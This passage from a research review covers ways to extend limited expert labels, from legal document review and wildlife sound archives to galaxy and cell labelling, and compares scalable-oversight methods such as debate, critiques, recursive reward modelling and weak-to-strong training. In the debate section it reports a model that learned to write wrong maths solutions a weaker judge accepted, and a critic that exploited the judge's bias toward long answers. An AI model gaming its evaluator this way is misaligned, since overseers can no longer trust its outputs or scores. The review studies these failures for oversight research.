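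The evidence is better for a version of CAL that learns from a fixed number of labels. Trained on 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions, it did about as well as the language model. It also agreed with the expert slightly more than those lawyers did. Of all the documents that either the expert or the classifier marked relevant, both marked 36%, compared with 32% for the expert and the lawyers. The sample had only 73 relevant documents, so this difference could be due to chance. The language model's overlap with the expert was 42% on its stricter setting and 28% on the looser one that gave it 88% recall.

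On this task, 2,000 labels were enough to match a modern language model, but at the team's pace they would take 50 to 65 hours to produce, compared with 18 hours for the prompt. In *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026), 23 respondents gave prices for both AI and attorney review, and 18 of them put AI review in a lower price band per document. The opioid trial is a single example on a much-publicised subject, which may have helped the model, and Redgrave has not released its prompts.

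The failure of the team's own quality check matters more for validation than either tool's score. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that the standard sample of discarded documents indicated 100% recall, when the true figure was 64%. If a reviewer wrongly rejected a relevant document, the software was trained on the mistake and the check couldn't detect it. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol would have had a good chance of catching such mistakes, because its expert relabels documents that reviewers rejected.

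The expert's labels were uncertain too. Redgrave showed the expert the model's reasoning on 151 documents that the expert had marked irrelevant and the model had marked relevant. The expert changed ten to relevant and six to borderline. Keeling presents this as a benefit of the tool. Cameron replies that nobody knows whether these changes were corrections or the expert was merely persuaded, since no second expert checked them and nobody tested whether the model's reasoning could also persuade him that documents he had marked relevant were irrelevant. Radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, so this objection is serious.

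### What opponents may now demand

Lawyers began to name language models in court papers in 2025, when the parties in *EEOC v. Tesla* proposed a protocol that allowed the models to be used for relevance review. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), LinkedIn told the plaintiffs that it would use the review tool aiR on 204,444 documents, and the plaintiffs asked for an audit. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery* (2026) reports that the judge treated aiR as a form of technology-assisted review (TAR) and refused the audit because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. A plaintiff must therefore show that something is wrong before seeing the quality figures, as the law firm Paul Hastings observes in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, even though those figures may be the only evidence of a problem.

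Other judges have allowed more. Two days later, in *FTC v. Uber*, a judge in the same district ordered Uber to hand over a sample of the irrelevant documents from its TAR training set. The software company DISCO attributes the difference to a specific complaint about the share of documents the tool had marked relevant, and to the lack of an earlier agreement on disclosure. In 2025, a court had let Uber audit how lawyers for passengers suing the company had judged their clients' social media posts.

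Some parties now agree in advance on how a review will be tested. The agreed order in *James v. Cerebras* (July 2026) requires logs of how prompts changed, a sample of the discarded documents at 95% confidence, and an elusion rate of at most 3%, as eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) reports. The elusion rate is the share of discarded documents that are relevant, so a review can meet the 3% limit and still miss many of the relevant documents. In the opioid trial, the team's review missed 26 of the 73 relevant documents in the expert's sample, but its elusion rate was 2.95% (26 of the 880 documents it would not have handed over). In a collection where only 1% of documents are relevant, a party could hand over nothing and still meet the limit, because its elusion rate would be 1%.

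## How far have expert labels been extended in scientific data?

On Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, researchers reviewed between 200 and 250 short sound clips for each of three native birds and used the resulting classifiers to search 268,576 hours of recordings. The recordings contain about 193 million five-second clips, or roughly 800,000 for every clip reviewed for a given bird. Scientists mostly want totals, such as how often a bird calls or how many sites it lives at, rather than labels for individual clips, and some of these totals are very sensitive to small error rates.

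### Searching sound archives

Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *The Search for Squawk*, describe the method behind the Christmas Island search, which they call *agile modelling*. It uses Perch, a Google model trained to recognise birds by their songs, and has five steps:

1. Perch turns every five-second clip in the archive into a representation of 1,280 numbers.
2. An ecologist supplies one recording of the sound she wants, and software ranks the clips by how similar their representations are to it.
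3. She listens to the top results and marks each one right or wrong.
4. Software trains a linear probe on her labels, usually in under a minute, and scores the archive again.
5. She labels more clips, either the highest-scoring ones or those near a score she chooses, and the software retrains the probe. She stops when the probe is good enough.

Perch never changes, so the slow first step happens only once. Finding the first example can be harder. The Christmas Island team had no recordings of the local goshawk, so they started from a similar-sounding species. For the local thrush, they listened through raw audio until they found three examples.

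The table shows the results there and in two other projects, on fish sounds at Indonesian coral reefs and on two endangered Hawaiian birds. The clip counts are the total review time divided by the average time per clip, and include clips used only for testing.

| Sounds | Review time per classifier | Clips reviewed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fish sounds | 20–41 minutes | 300–450 | 97–100% |
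| Three Christmas Island birds | 25–43 minutes | 200–250 | 96–100% |
| ʻAkiapōlāʻau, adults and juveniles | 1.6–3.7 hours | 1,000–4,500 | 97–98% |
| ʻAlawī, adults and juveniles | 2.2–4.2 hours | 4,000–7,500 | 83–89% |

The ʻalawī classifiers used the most labels and performed worst. The Hawaiian team searched until it had a fixed number of positive examples, then trained once, without the loop. The ʻalawī also sounds like other birds in the same forest, which the team had not included in the training data. Calls of one of these birds, the Hawaiʻi ʻamakihi, often got high scores. Labelling some ʻamakihi calls would probably have helped more than adding ʻalawī examples. The 100 highest-scoring clips for adult ʻalawī were all correct, so checking only the best matches would have missed the problem.

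A seed set can also miss some of a species' call types. The Christmas Island thrush has two calls, a "chuck" and a "chitter", and the team searched for each separately. In simulations with birds from the American West Coast, starting from one example of each call type generally improved detection of the rarer type, with almost no loss in detection of the more common one.

With 100 simulated labels, features from recent models trained on birdsong worked much better than features from models trained on general YouTube audio, even for Colombian frogs.

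In one Hawaiian test, reviewers took 109 seconds per positive example scanning seven hours of audio by hand, and 2.5 seconds using the search. That 43-fold gain is for an abundant bird, present in 472 of the top 500 results. The two times may also not be strictly comparable, because reviewers drew boxes around songs when scanning by hand but judged five-second clips when using the search.

Learning many sounds at once takes more labels. In *BioDCASE* (2026), McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues describe a competition held that year in which classifiers using a newer version of Perch learned between 7 and 41 species or call types from 500 labelled clips. The best method of choosing the clips had an average precision of 0.507, averaged over the whole labelling process, compared with 0.401 for random choice. A perfect score is 1. The gain over random choice ranged from 8% for Antarctic whales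 to 67% for birds around Californian mountain lakes.

### Counting calls without a cut-off

To estimate how common a sound is, Dumoulin and colleagues sort the clips by score into bins that hold the lowest 50%, the next 25%, the next 12.5% and so on. An expert checks the same number of clips from each bin, and the share of all clips that contain a call is

P(call) = Σ P(call | bin) × P(bin)

Suppose there are four bins, holding 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the clips, and the expert finds calls in 0%, 2%, 10% and 60% of the clips she checks from each. The estimated share of all clips that contain calls is then 9.25%. Counting only the clips in the top bin as calls, and all of them, would have given 12.5%, about a third too high. The clips she checks are an audit sample with unequal probabilities of selection, like the ones described earlier. *All Thresholds Barred* (2024), which tested the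 method on simulated and real recordings, found that checking more clips reduced the error even with no improvement to the classifier.

The lowest bin is the weak point because it holds nearly half the archive. If the expert checks 30 clips from it and hears no calls, up to about 10% of the bin's clips could still contain one, which is nearly 5% of the archive. The Christmas Island emerald dove calls in only about 4% of clips, so its classifier's estimated AUC of 99.9% depends on almost no low-scoring clips containing calls, which a few dozen checks can't establish.

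On the coral reefs, the classifiers counted an average of 483 fish sounds a day at healthy sites, 369 at restored sites and 72 at degraded sites. Counts at healthy sites varied so much (the standard deviation was 342) that the difference between healthy and restored sites means little. Classifier errors would not easily explain the fivefold difference between restored and degraded sites, unless the classifiers missed most of the fish sounds at degraded sites.

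### Galaxy Zoo and Zoobot

Galaxy Zoo is a website where volunteers answer questions about images of galaxies, such as whether a galaxy is smooth or has visible features, and how many spiral arms it has. Few volunteers are professional astronomers, so the reference label for each image is the share of volunteers who choose each answer. Zoobot is a neural network that predicts these shares.

Zoobot's largest current task is labeling galaxies in images from the European space telescope Euclid. The November 2026 release lists more than 900 million galaxies (Aussel, 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*). Most are too small or faint to show any structure, and Zoobot labels only the brighter or larger ones. This group is four times as large as in the previous release, Q1 (*Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)*, 2026). The published tests of how well Zoobot agrees with volunteers on Euclid images come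 from Q1.

Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025) describe those tests in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*. A companion paper with the same title (2025) reports that Zoobot had already learned from 820,000 images and more than 100 million votes in earlier Galaxy Zoo projects. For Euclid, 9,976 volunteers added 2.9 million annotations of 114,000 galaxies. Walmsley and colleagues then left the network unchanged and trained only a linear probe on its representations.

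A model extended volunteers' annotations to 380,111 galaxies, only about three for each one the volunteers had seen. If the same annotations are eventually extended to the 100 million or so galaxies that Euclid should show in detail, there will be nearly 900 for each one the volunteers saw.

Most of the training galaxies got five volunteers each, while earlier projects had often used 40. This spread the volunteers' time over more galaxies but made each vote share very noisy, with a standard error of up to 22 percentage points. For testing, 25 volunteers looked at each of 3,500 randomly chosen galaxies.

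Zoobot matched the volunteers' answer more than 99% of the time on seven of 13 questions, and at least 95% of the time on the rest, for galaxies where at least 80% of volunteers agreed. But galaxies that people agree on are likely to be easy for a network too. Agreement was lower across all 3,500 galaxies, partly because the volunteers' majority answer is uncertain. If 45% of all volunteers would call a galaxy "featured", a random 25 will produce a majority for "featured" about 31% of the time, and a perfect model would then appear to be wrong. Walmsley and colleagues simulated a perfect model and found that Zoobot fell short of it, mainly because Zoobot chose "featured" slightly too often. This bias would inflate a count of featured galaxies.

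Zoobot's predicted vote shares were typically within 10 percentage points of the actual ones. With 25 votes, a share near one half has a standard error of 10 points, so even perfect predictions would miss by about that much on divided questions. The error was 4 points for whether a disc is seen edge-on and 17 points for whether a galaxy has two spiral arms. The 17-point error is too large to be explained by the number of votes.

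Nearly half of the labelled galaxies (184,395) were fainter and smaller than those the volunteers saw. Walmsley and colleagues make no claim about Zoobot's accuracy on this group because it has no reference labels, though experts who looked at examples thought it worked about as well. The catalogue marks these galaxies so that users can exclude them. The November 2026 release uses the same lower size limit for its official labels.

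Simulations are another way to test labels on galaxies that are hard to see. Many spiral galaxies have a bar, a straight band of stars across the centre. If Zoobot finds fewer bars in distant galaxies, bars may be rarer there, or the images may be too blurred to show them. To address this, *The detectability of bars at high redshift* (2026) runs Zoobot on simulated galaxies processed to look like Euclid images.

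Zoobot is also used to select which images volunteers see. In the Cosmic Dawn project, described in *Galaxy Zoo* (2025), it classified the simplest objects, left the harder images to volunteers and was retrained as their votes came in. Volunteers contributed almost four million classifications to a catalogue of over 41,000 galaxies.

The representations can help people find categories that nobody labelled. Volunteers were never asked to identify mergers of several galaxies, but Walmsley and colleagues found them by listing the featured galaxies least likely to have spiral arms. An astronomer still had to inspect the list to see what the galaxies had in common. Without that step, automatic labelling can give examples of a new category an existing label, as it does in cell biology.

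### Cell types missing from the reference

Biologists can now measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. Experts use these measurements to name the cell types in a large reference collection, or atlas, and software then transfers the names to cells from new samples. The core of the Human Lung Cell Atlas, for example, has 584,944 healthy cells of 61 types.

Seurat, a widely used tool, first places the reference cells and the new cells in a shared representation. It then finds *anchors*, pairs of cells from the two collections that are each other's nearest neighbours, and uses them to transfer labels from the reference cells to the new ones. The review *Computational modelling of cell identity* notes that this can fail when the two collections are very different, or when technical differences between batches outweigh the biological ones.

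Label transfer cannot identify cell types that are missing from the reference. *scExtract* calls this a fundamental limitation, whichever reference is used. The usual safeguard is to require a minimum confidence for each label. *Mapping Gene Expression to an Interpretable Semantic Space* used a vote of each cell's 50 nearest reference cells, with closer cells counting for more, to label 53,331 lung cells marked "Unknown". A label counted as confident if it received at least 80% of the weighted vote. *An Integrative Strategy Delineates Modular Metabolic Remodeling and Potential Therapeutic Targets* applied a similar rule with a different tool, marking cells as ambiguous if their best score was below a threshold such as 0.6.

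Such a rule works for a cell that lies between two known types, because its neighbours disagree, but not for a new type that lies far beyond a single known one. Suppose all 50 nearest reference cells are macrophages (a kind of immune cell), but all are far away. Scaling the votes removes the overall distance, so "macrophage" scores 1.0, as it would for a real macrophage. The method therefore also needs a limit on distance, or a measure of how much evidence reaches each cell, like the "virtual labels" that Klees and colleagues used for images.

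Some biologists label whole groups of cells. *Single-Cell Epigenomics Uncovers Heterochromatin Instability and Transcription Factor Dysfunction*, a study of ageing mouse brains, gave a group a label if more than 80% of its cells matched the same reference type. The researchers labelled the other groups by hand, using genes known to mark particular types. Labelling by hand gives experts a chance to notice a new type that forms its own group and matches nothing well. But up to a fifth of the cells in a group that met the 80% threshold may have matched something else, and any rare type among them would get the majority's label.

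Forced labels can also distort comparisons between patients. If 20% of the cells in a diseased lung are macrophages and another 10% belong to an unknown type that software labels "macrophage", the disease will seem to have raised the share of macrophages to 30%.

Recent tests show that transfer is difficult even without new types. *A vision foundation model for single-cell biology via spatial gene cartography* (2026) tested a new model, scVision, on 53 cell types from several organs, using a study absent from its training data. With 1 to 50 labelled cells per type, older methods that used the raw gene measurements never exceeded 5% accuracy, averaged over types, while guessing would give about 2%. scVision named the cells most accurately. Another model, scFoundation, formed slightly tighter clusters (0.80 against 0.78 on a measure of how often neighbours share a type) but was far worse at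 naming cells. Neat clusters in a new sample therefore don't guarantee that labels from another study will transfer to them.

*Compiling, Validating, and Using Human Reference Atlas Cell Type Annotation Crosswalks* (2026) reports that annotations are fairly consistent for well-known cell types, such as mast cells, and vary most for rare ones. Some of this variation arises because experts and tools use different terms, or different levels of detail, for the same or closely related cells. Anyone comparing tools has to match the names first, or they will count some correct labels as errors.

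### When false detections change an estimate

Ecologists often want to know a species' *occupancy*, the share of sites where it lives. The standard model uses repeated surveys to allow for missed detections. If each survey has a 30% chance of detecting a species that is present, ten surveys will all miss it only 3% of the time. But the model assumes that every detection is real, and false detections accumulate as recordings get longer. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* warns that false detections can inflate occupancy estimates and lead to wrong conclusions about what influences occupancy.

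On Christmas Island, the team detected the goshawk and the thrush at all 82 recording sites. Each site produced about 2.4 million clips on average, so one false detection per million clips would make a bird seem present at about 90% of the sites where it was absent. The team counted only high-confidence detections, but a few hundred test labels are too few to rule out errors that rare. Detection rates, which varied considerably between sites, are better evidence of where the birds spend their time.

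*Passive Acoustic Data as Phenological Distributions* reports that, in recordings from Olympic National Park in Washington State, Townsend's warbler was detected in fewer places as the researchers required a higher probability that each detection was real. The bird's estimated range would therefore depend on the probability cut-off. A stricter cut-off also removes real calls, so the smallest range isn't necessarily the right one.

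*A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* (Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to correct these estimates for black howler monkeys at 58 sites in Belize. The recorders were meant to detect gunshots, but the monkeys' howls repeatedly triggered them. At the chosen cut-off, the classifier had a recall of 85% and a precision of 92%. The researchers checked 4,829 recordings to establish as well as they could where the monkeys were, then compared each method's estimate with what they found.

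The simplest correction gave an accurate estimate of occupancy with little checking. A person listened to recordings that the classifier had scored highly, discarded the false detections and put the rest into the standard model. In one version, the listener checked only the top-scoring recording from every third day, a total of 580 recordings, or 39 minutes of audio.

Other methods keep the false detections and add their probability to the model:

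P(detection) = *p*₁₁ at an occupied site, and *p*₁₀ at an empty one

Without checked recordings, this model can't determine which sites are occupied. If half of the sites have detections on 70% of days and the other half on 10%, either half could be the occupied one, so the researcher has to assume that *p*₁₁ is the higher rate. Such models were sometimes as accurate as listening, but their estimates changed with the cut-off and other settings, and nobody could have known the right settings beforehand. For species that are easy to detect and have a good classifier, Katsis and colleagues recommend listening. A quiet species with a poor classifier might need the more complicated models. *Integrated distribution modeling resolves asynchrony between bat population impacts and occupancy trends* uses one of these models for North American bats, combining automatic identifications with a manually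 reviewed subset.

Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, combine classifier scores with expert checks in another way. At an occupied site, the chance that an unchecked recording contains the species is given by

log odds = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + ℓ

where *p* is the usual chance of detection and ℓ measures how much more typical the score is of a real detection than of a false one. A high score therefore makes occupancy more likely without proving it. If an expert checks the recording, her label replaces the score.

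The software picks the recordings whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about occupancy and what influences it. These recordings are deliberately unrepresentative, unlike the random audit sample in basic prediction-powered inference, so the result depends more on the model being right. On bird recordings and camera-trap photographs, the method reached conclusions close to those from complete human labels and needed substantially fewer checks than untargeted review. The tests covered only the 50 most common birds and the 25 most common species in the photographs, because the rarest species are difficult to model even with every label.

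## How does this compare with other ways of overseeing AI with limited human judgment?

The physicians, lawyers and ecologists in the last three sections could usually judge a single scan, email or recording but were short of time. Many other proposals for overseeing AI deal with outputs that the available people can't judge reliably, however long they take. If the hospital asked a model for a 40-page statistical analysis of whether the new blood thinner causes bleeding, the drug safety specialist might read it for a week and still not know whether it was right, so she would have no reliable labels to propagate.

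Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, use the term "scalable oversight" for both problems, applying it wherever human judgment is "unreliable or expensive". A hospital can get a rough idea of which problem it has by giving two specialists the same 30 cases and an hour for each, instead of three minutes. If the extra time leads them to agree, propagation is worth trying. If they still disagree, or agree only because both accept the model's conclusion, the hospital needs a way to improve the judgments themselves.

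### Debate

In a *debate*, two copies of a model argue for opposing answers, and a human judge who knows less than they do only has to pick the winner. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than lying convincingly, in which case training models to win debates would make them more truthful.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. Its 507 participants judged statements about ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false general belief about their topic. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.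 In another experiment, a single AI adviser argued for one statement, which was true half the time, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The final accuracy of 57.6% is within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing, because the percentages imply that only about 92 people judged the debates. Debate did correct false beliefs, but a hospital couldn't rely on one such verdict. Combining several people's independent verdicts, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of all verdicts.

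AI judges had mixed results after reading the debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. This is a problem for developers, who need far more verdicts for training than people can give.

An AI judge can still be good enough for training if a critic helps it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems and rewarded it when a weaker Gemini model judged its solution correct. The model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic and was rewarded in that role when the judge rejected a solution. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The model's accuracy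 peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers.

The two extra points matter less than the stability, because without correct answers nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. But the debate worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge in this way unless developers restrict them.

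### Critiques, and judges who have seen the answer

A single critique may be nearly as good as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models answer programming problems and visual puzzles. The same model also acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with each answer and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with a judge who heard only the model that gave the answer defend it, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. Leaving out the later rounds of argument had no measurable effect.

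The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's points instead of repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can check both conditions before relying on a critic. To do so, they need some cases with known answers, and in medicine or law experts would have to supply those answers.

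*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examined a further weakness of human judges in two studies. In the first, 192 people answered hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban after talking with a language model that they knew was usually but not always right. They got 71% right, while the model alone got 75%. The half who had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but not overall.

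In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. Freelancers got 73% right with the suggestions and 74% without, while ten people who worked without any AI got 73%. Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and a bonus of $15 per correct answer did not prevent this. The suggestions may have been poor, since experts considered only about 40% of them likely to help.

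These results cast doubt on some earlier successes. In Bowman and colleagues' 2022 sandwiching experiments, people working with a model did better than both the model alone and people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn did worse. Participants may have done well simply by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model knows everything they know.

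Propagation can suffer from the same bias if experts see the model's output before they label, as the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions did. The specialist should therefore label both her seed notes and her audit sample before she sees any model's answers.

### Breaking a task into parts

Judging a 40-page analysis is easier with assistants who check the data, the statistics and the citations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training such assistants in stages. In this method, called *recursive reward modelling*, people use a reward model to train one model, which then helps them evaluate the outputs of the next, more capable one.

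*Iterated amplification*, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed the same year, also works in stages. A person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to copies of a model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses the improved model for still harder questions. In both methods, people judge small pieces of work, or work that assistants have already checked.

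Leike and colleagues assume that evaluating an outcome is often easier than producing it. They acknowledge that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer may mean working it out again. One example is "Did the drug cause this patient's liver injury?" They argue that evaluation becomes easier again if the answer comes with an explanation. The specialist could then check separately whether the drug came before the injury, whether the dose was high enough and whether tests ruled out hepatitis. But if an assistant leaves out a question that matters, such as what other drugs the patient took, the conclusion can be wrong even when every answer she checks is right.

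*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) describes a system of this kind that needs very little outside judgment. Its model splits a task among copies of itself and writes the criteria for grading each part. An outside judge helps only to train the model to write these criteria. The system beat earlier recursive agents by 5.4 and 13.1 points on two sets of text-based tasks. However, software could check the final result of each task, so the experiment does not show how the system would perform on tasks whose results nobody can check.

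### Written principles and rubrics

Experts can also write down how to judge a case and let a model apply the instructions. In *constitutional AI*, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares responses according to a short list of principles, and its choices replace human preference labels in part of the training. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), a test of medical advice, 262 physicians helped write more detailed instructions, with criteria specific to each of 5,000 conversations. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets.

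Some instructions are much more general. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces an early prompt that tells the model to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth and to ignore the length and order of the two responses. Length may still affect the model's judgments, so such a prompt needs testing.

In the opioid document trial, which gives the most direct comparison with labels, a prompted language model did about as well as a classifier trained on 2,000 labels and took less than half the human time. Written criteria are also easier to change. If the specialist decides to count mild rashes as reactions, she can edit one line instead of rereading her seed notes.

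Her criteria will work less well if she recognises reactions partly from experience she can't put into words. Labelled examples can convey some of that knowledge. A missing criterion also affects every case of its kind, much like a gap in the seed set. She can find such gaps by labelling random notes herself and comparing her labels with the model's.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

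Sometimes no single expert knows the answer but several can each exclude part of it. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness isn't a heart condition without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgments to measure how often a model is right. For each question, software picks one of the *K* possible answers at random and asks a specialist in that field whether it is correct. If the specialist says no, the model's accuracy can be estimated as

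*A* = (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2)

where *q* is the share of these rejected options that the model had also avoided. With four options, a wrong answer has a one in three chance of matching the rejected option. If the model chose the rejected option 5% of the time, it must be wrong about 15% of the time, and the formula gives 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

A "no" is less informative than a full label. Matching the precision of one full label takes 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* "no" answers, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the accuracy. That is about 3.4 with four options and 85% accuracy, but 71 with 16 options and 20% accuracy, which is close to the conditions in one of the paper's tests on financial reports. The formula also magnifies specialists' errors. If they shift *q* by one percentage point, the estimate shifts by three points with four options and 15 points with 16.

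Yin and colleagues generated the specialists' answers from known correct ones, so their experiments confirm the formula but don't measure how accurate real specialists would be. They also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which is correct.

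### Weak-to-strong generalization

In *weak-to-strong generalization*, researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one and see whether the student becomes better than its teacher. The weak model stands in for people who supervise a model more capable than they are. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) summarises the original 2023 result: a model at GPT-4's level, trained only on labels from one at GPT-2's level, recovered a substantial part of the gap between them. The usual measure is

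gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy. A score of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means that wrong labels did it no lasting harm. As described earlier, a student can correct its teacher when wrongly labelled cases have enough correctly labelled neighbours.

Methods for this have improved quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

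One of the methods Claude found, which recovered 75%, closely resembles propagation. It scores each weak label on four criteria, including whether a probe can predict the label from the strong model's embeddings and whether similar examples have the same label. The student then trains only on the best-scoring half of the examples.

But correct labels guided the search. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered, which can't be calculated without the right answers. People supervising a model on questions they can't answer would have no such score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. The team found no statistically significant gain when it tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal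 training system.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) combines weak labels from a teacher model with a set of correct ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use questions with known answers from one test to train a small network that predicts, from the teacher's activations, which of the teacher's labels are right. They then apply this network to unlabelled questions from other tests and train the student model only on the labels the network rates highest. In one case, a 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8% on multiple-choice questions before training and 74.7% after training on randomly chosen weak labels. It scored 80.9% with the selected labels, almost the same as with correct labels (81.2%).

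The selection also worked on harder questions of the same kind. When a network trained on ordinary competition maths chose answers to olympiad problems, 69% of the answers it chose were correct, although the teacher was weak at such problems. Training students on those answers improved them more than 90% as much as training on correct answers would have. The selection worked less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles, so a network trained on diagnosis questions may not be able to tell which labels on hospital notes to trust.

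### A few good labels or many poor ones?

Most weak-to-strong experiments give the student only poor labels. A hospital could instead spend part of its budget on the specialist and part on cheaper labels from nurses or a language model. Mallen and Belrose looked for the best split, pricing a correct label at $1 and a weak label from a small model at 10 cents. They trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. The table shows the best result for each budget, averaged over three tasks in which the model judged whether an answer was correct.

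| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that should be weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Many weak labels teach the model more than a few correct ones when the budget is very small, but they are a waste of money when it is large. For budgets in between, using both works best. The weak labels teach the model roughly what the task is, and the correct ones then fix some of its mistakes. With a budget of $257, the best mix was roughly 135 correct labels and 1,200 weak ones.

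The specialist's 300 labels are equivalent to a budget of $300, so the hospital might also benefit from a mix, with the specialist labeling about 160 notes and the rest of the budget spent on 1,400 cheap labels. But the small model that produced the weak labels in these experiments was trained on 8,000 correct ones, and a hospital with that many expert labels would hardly need the method.

Larger models also seem to need fewer labels of either kind. On a general knowledge test, between 256 and 1,024 correct examples did not reliably elicit the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's knowledge, but they elicited most of the 70-billion-parameter version's. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with 16 examples or fewer. Those questions cover knowledge that appears often in training data, so eliciting the specialist's judgments may take more examples.

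Later work has looked for ways to direct experts to the poor labels most likely to be wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), GPT-4o criticises its own labels and sends the doubtful ones to people. With perfect criticism, people would review only the wrong labels. GPT-4o's criticism was imperfect, but having people review 10% more labels than were wrong nearly removed the resulting loss of performance on four of six datasets. The hospital's propagation rule mislabelled 290 notes, so correcting them all with a perfect critic would take 290 expert judgments, close to the specialist's 300.

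### The methods side by side

The table compares how much expert time each method needs, how much it relies on what the model has learned, how prone it is to shared errors, whether it can be audited, and whether it can be used on new kinds of cases.

| Method | Expert time | Reliance on the model | Shared errors | Audit by experts | New kinds of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | A few hundred labels, plus an audit | Representations must separate the classes | Among similar cases | Yes | Poor if the seed set lacks them |
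| Debate and critiques | A verdict per case, unless a model judges | Models must find and explain the flaws | Wherever the judge has a bias | Only where answers are known | Possible, but human accuracy is still low |
| Recursive methods | Judgments on parts of a task | Assistants must check their parts correctly | Early mistakes can affect later stages | Of the parts, but perhaps not the whole | Possible if the task splits well |
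| Principles and rubrics | Hours of writing, plus an audit | The model must apply the text correctly | Wherever a criterion is missing | Yes, if experts can judge the cases | Good if the criteria still apply |
| Partitioned supervision | Many short answers from several specialists | None, when measuring accuracy | Where a specialist has a bias | It is a form of audit | Only with a fixed list of answers |
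| Weak-to-strong | None for the weak labels, some to select or test them | The student must already know much of the task | Inherited from the teacher | Only where answers are known | Uncertain, especially in a new format |

Debate saves little expert time if experts are the judges. The debates Carro and colleagues used could be 600 words long, which takes about three minutes to read. The specialist needs about as long to read a note, so judging a debate about each of the 9,700 pool notes would take her as long as reading the notes. For this kind of task, debate makes sense only if other people or a model can judge most cases, or if she uses it for a few hard ones.

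Propagation is easier to audit than debate because it deals with cases that experts can judge. Nobody can label an audit sample of debates about questions that no expert can answer, so researchers test debate on questions with known answers and have to assume that it works equally well on questions without them.

### Using them together

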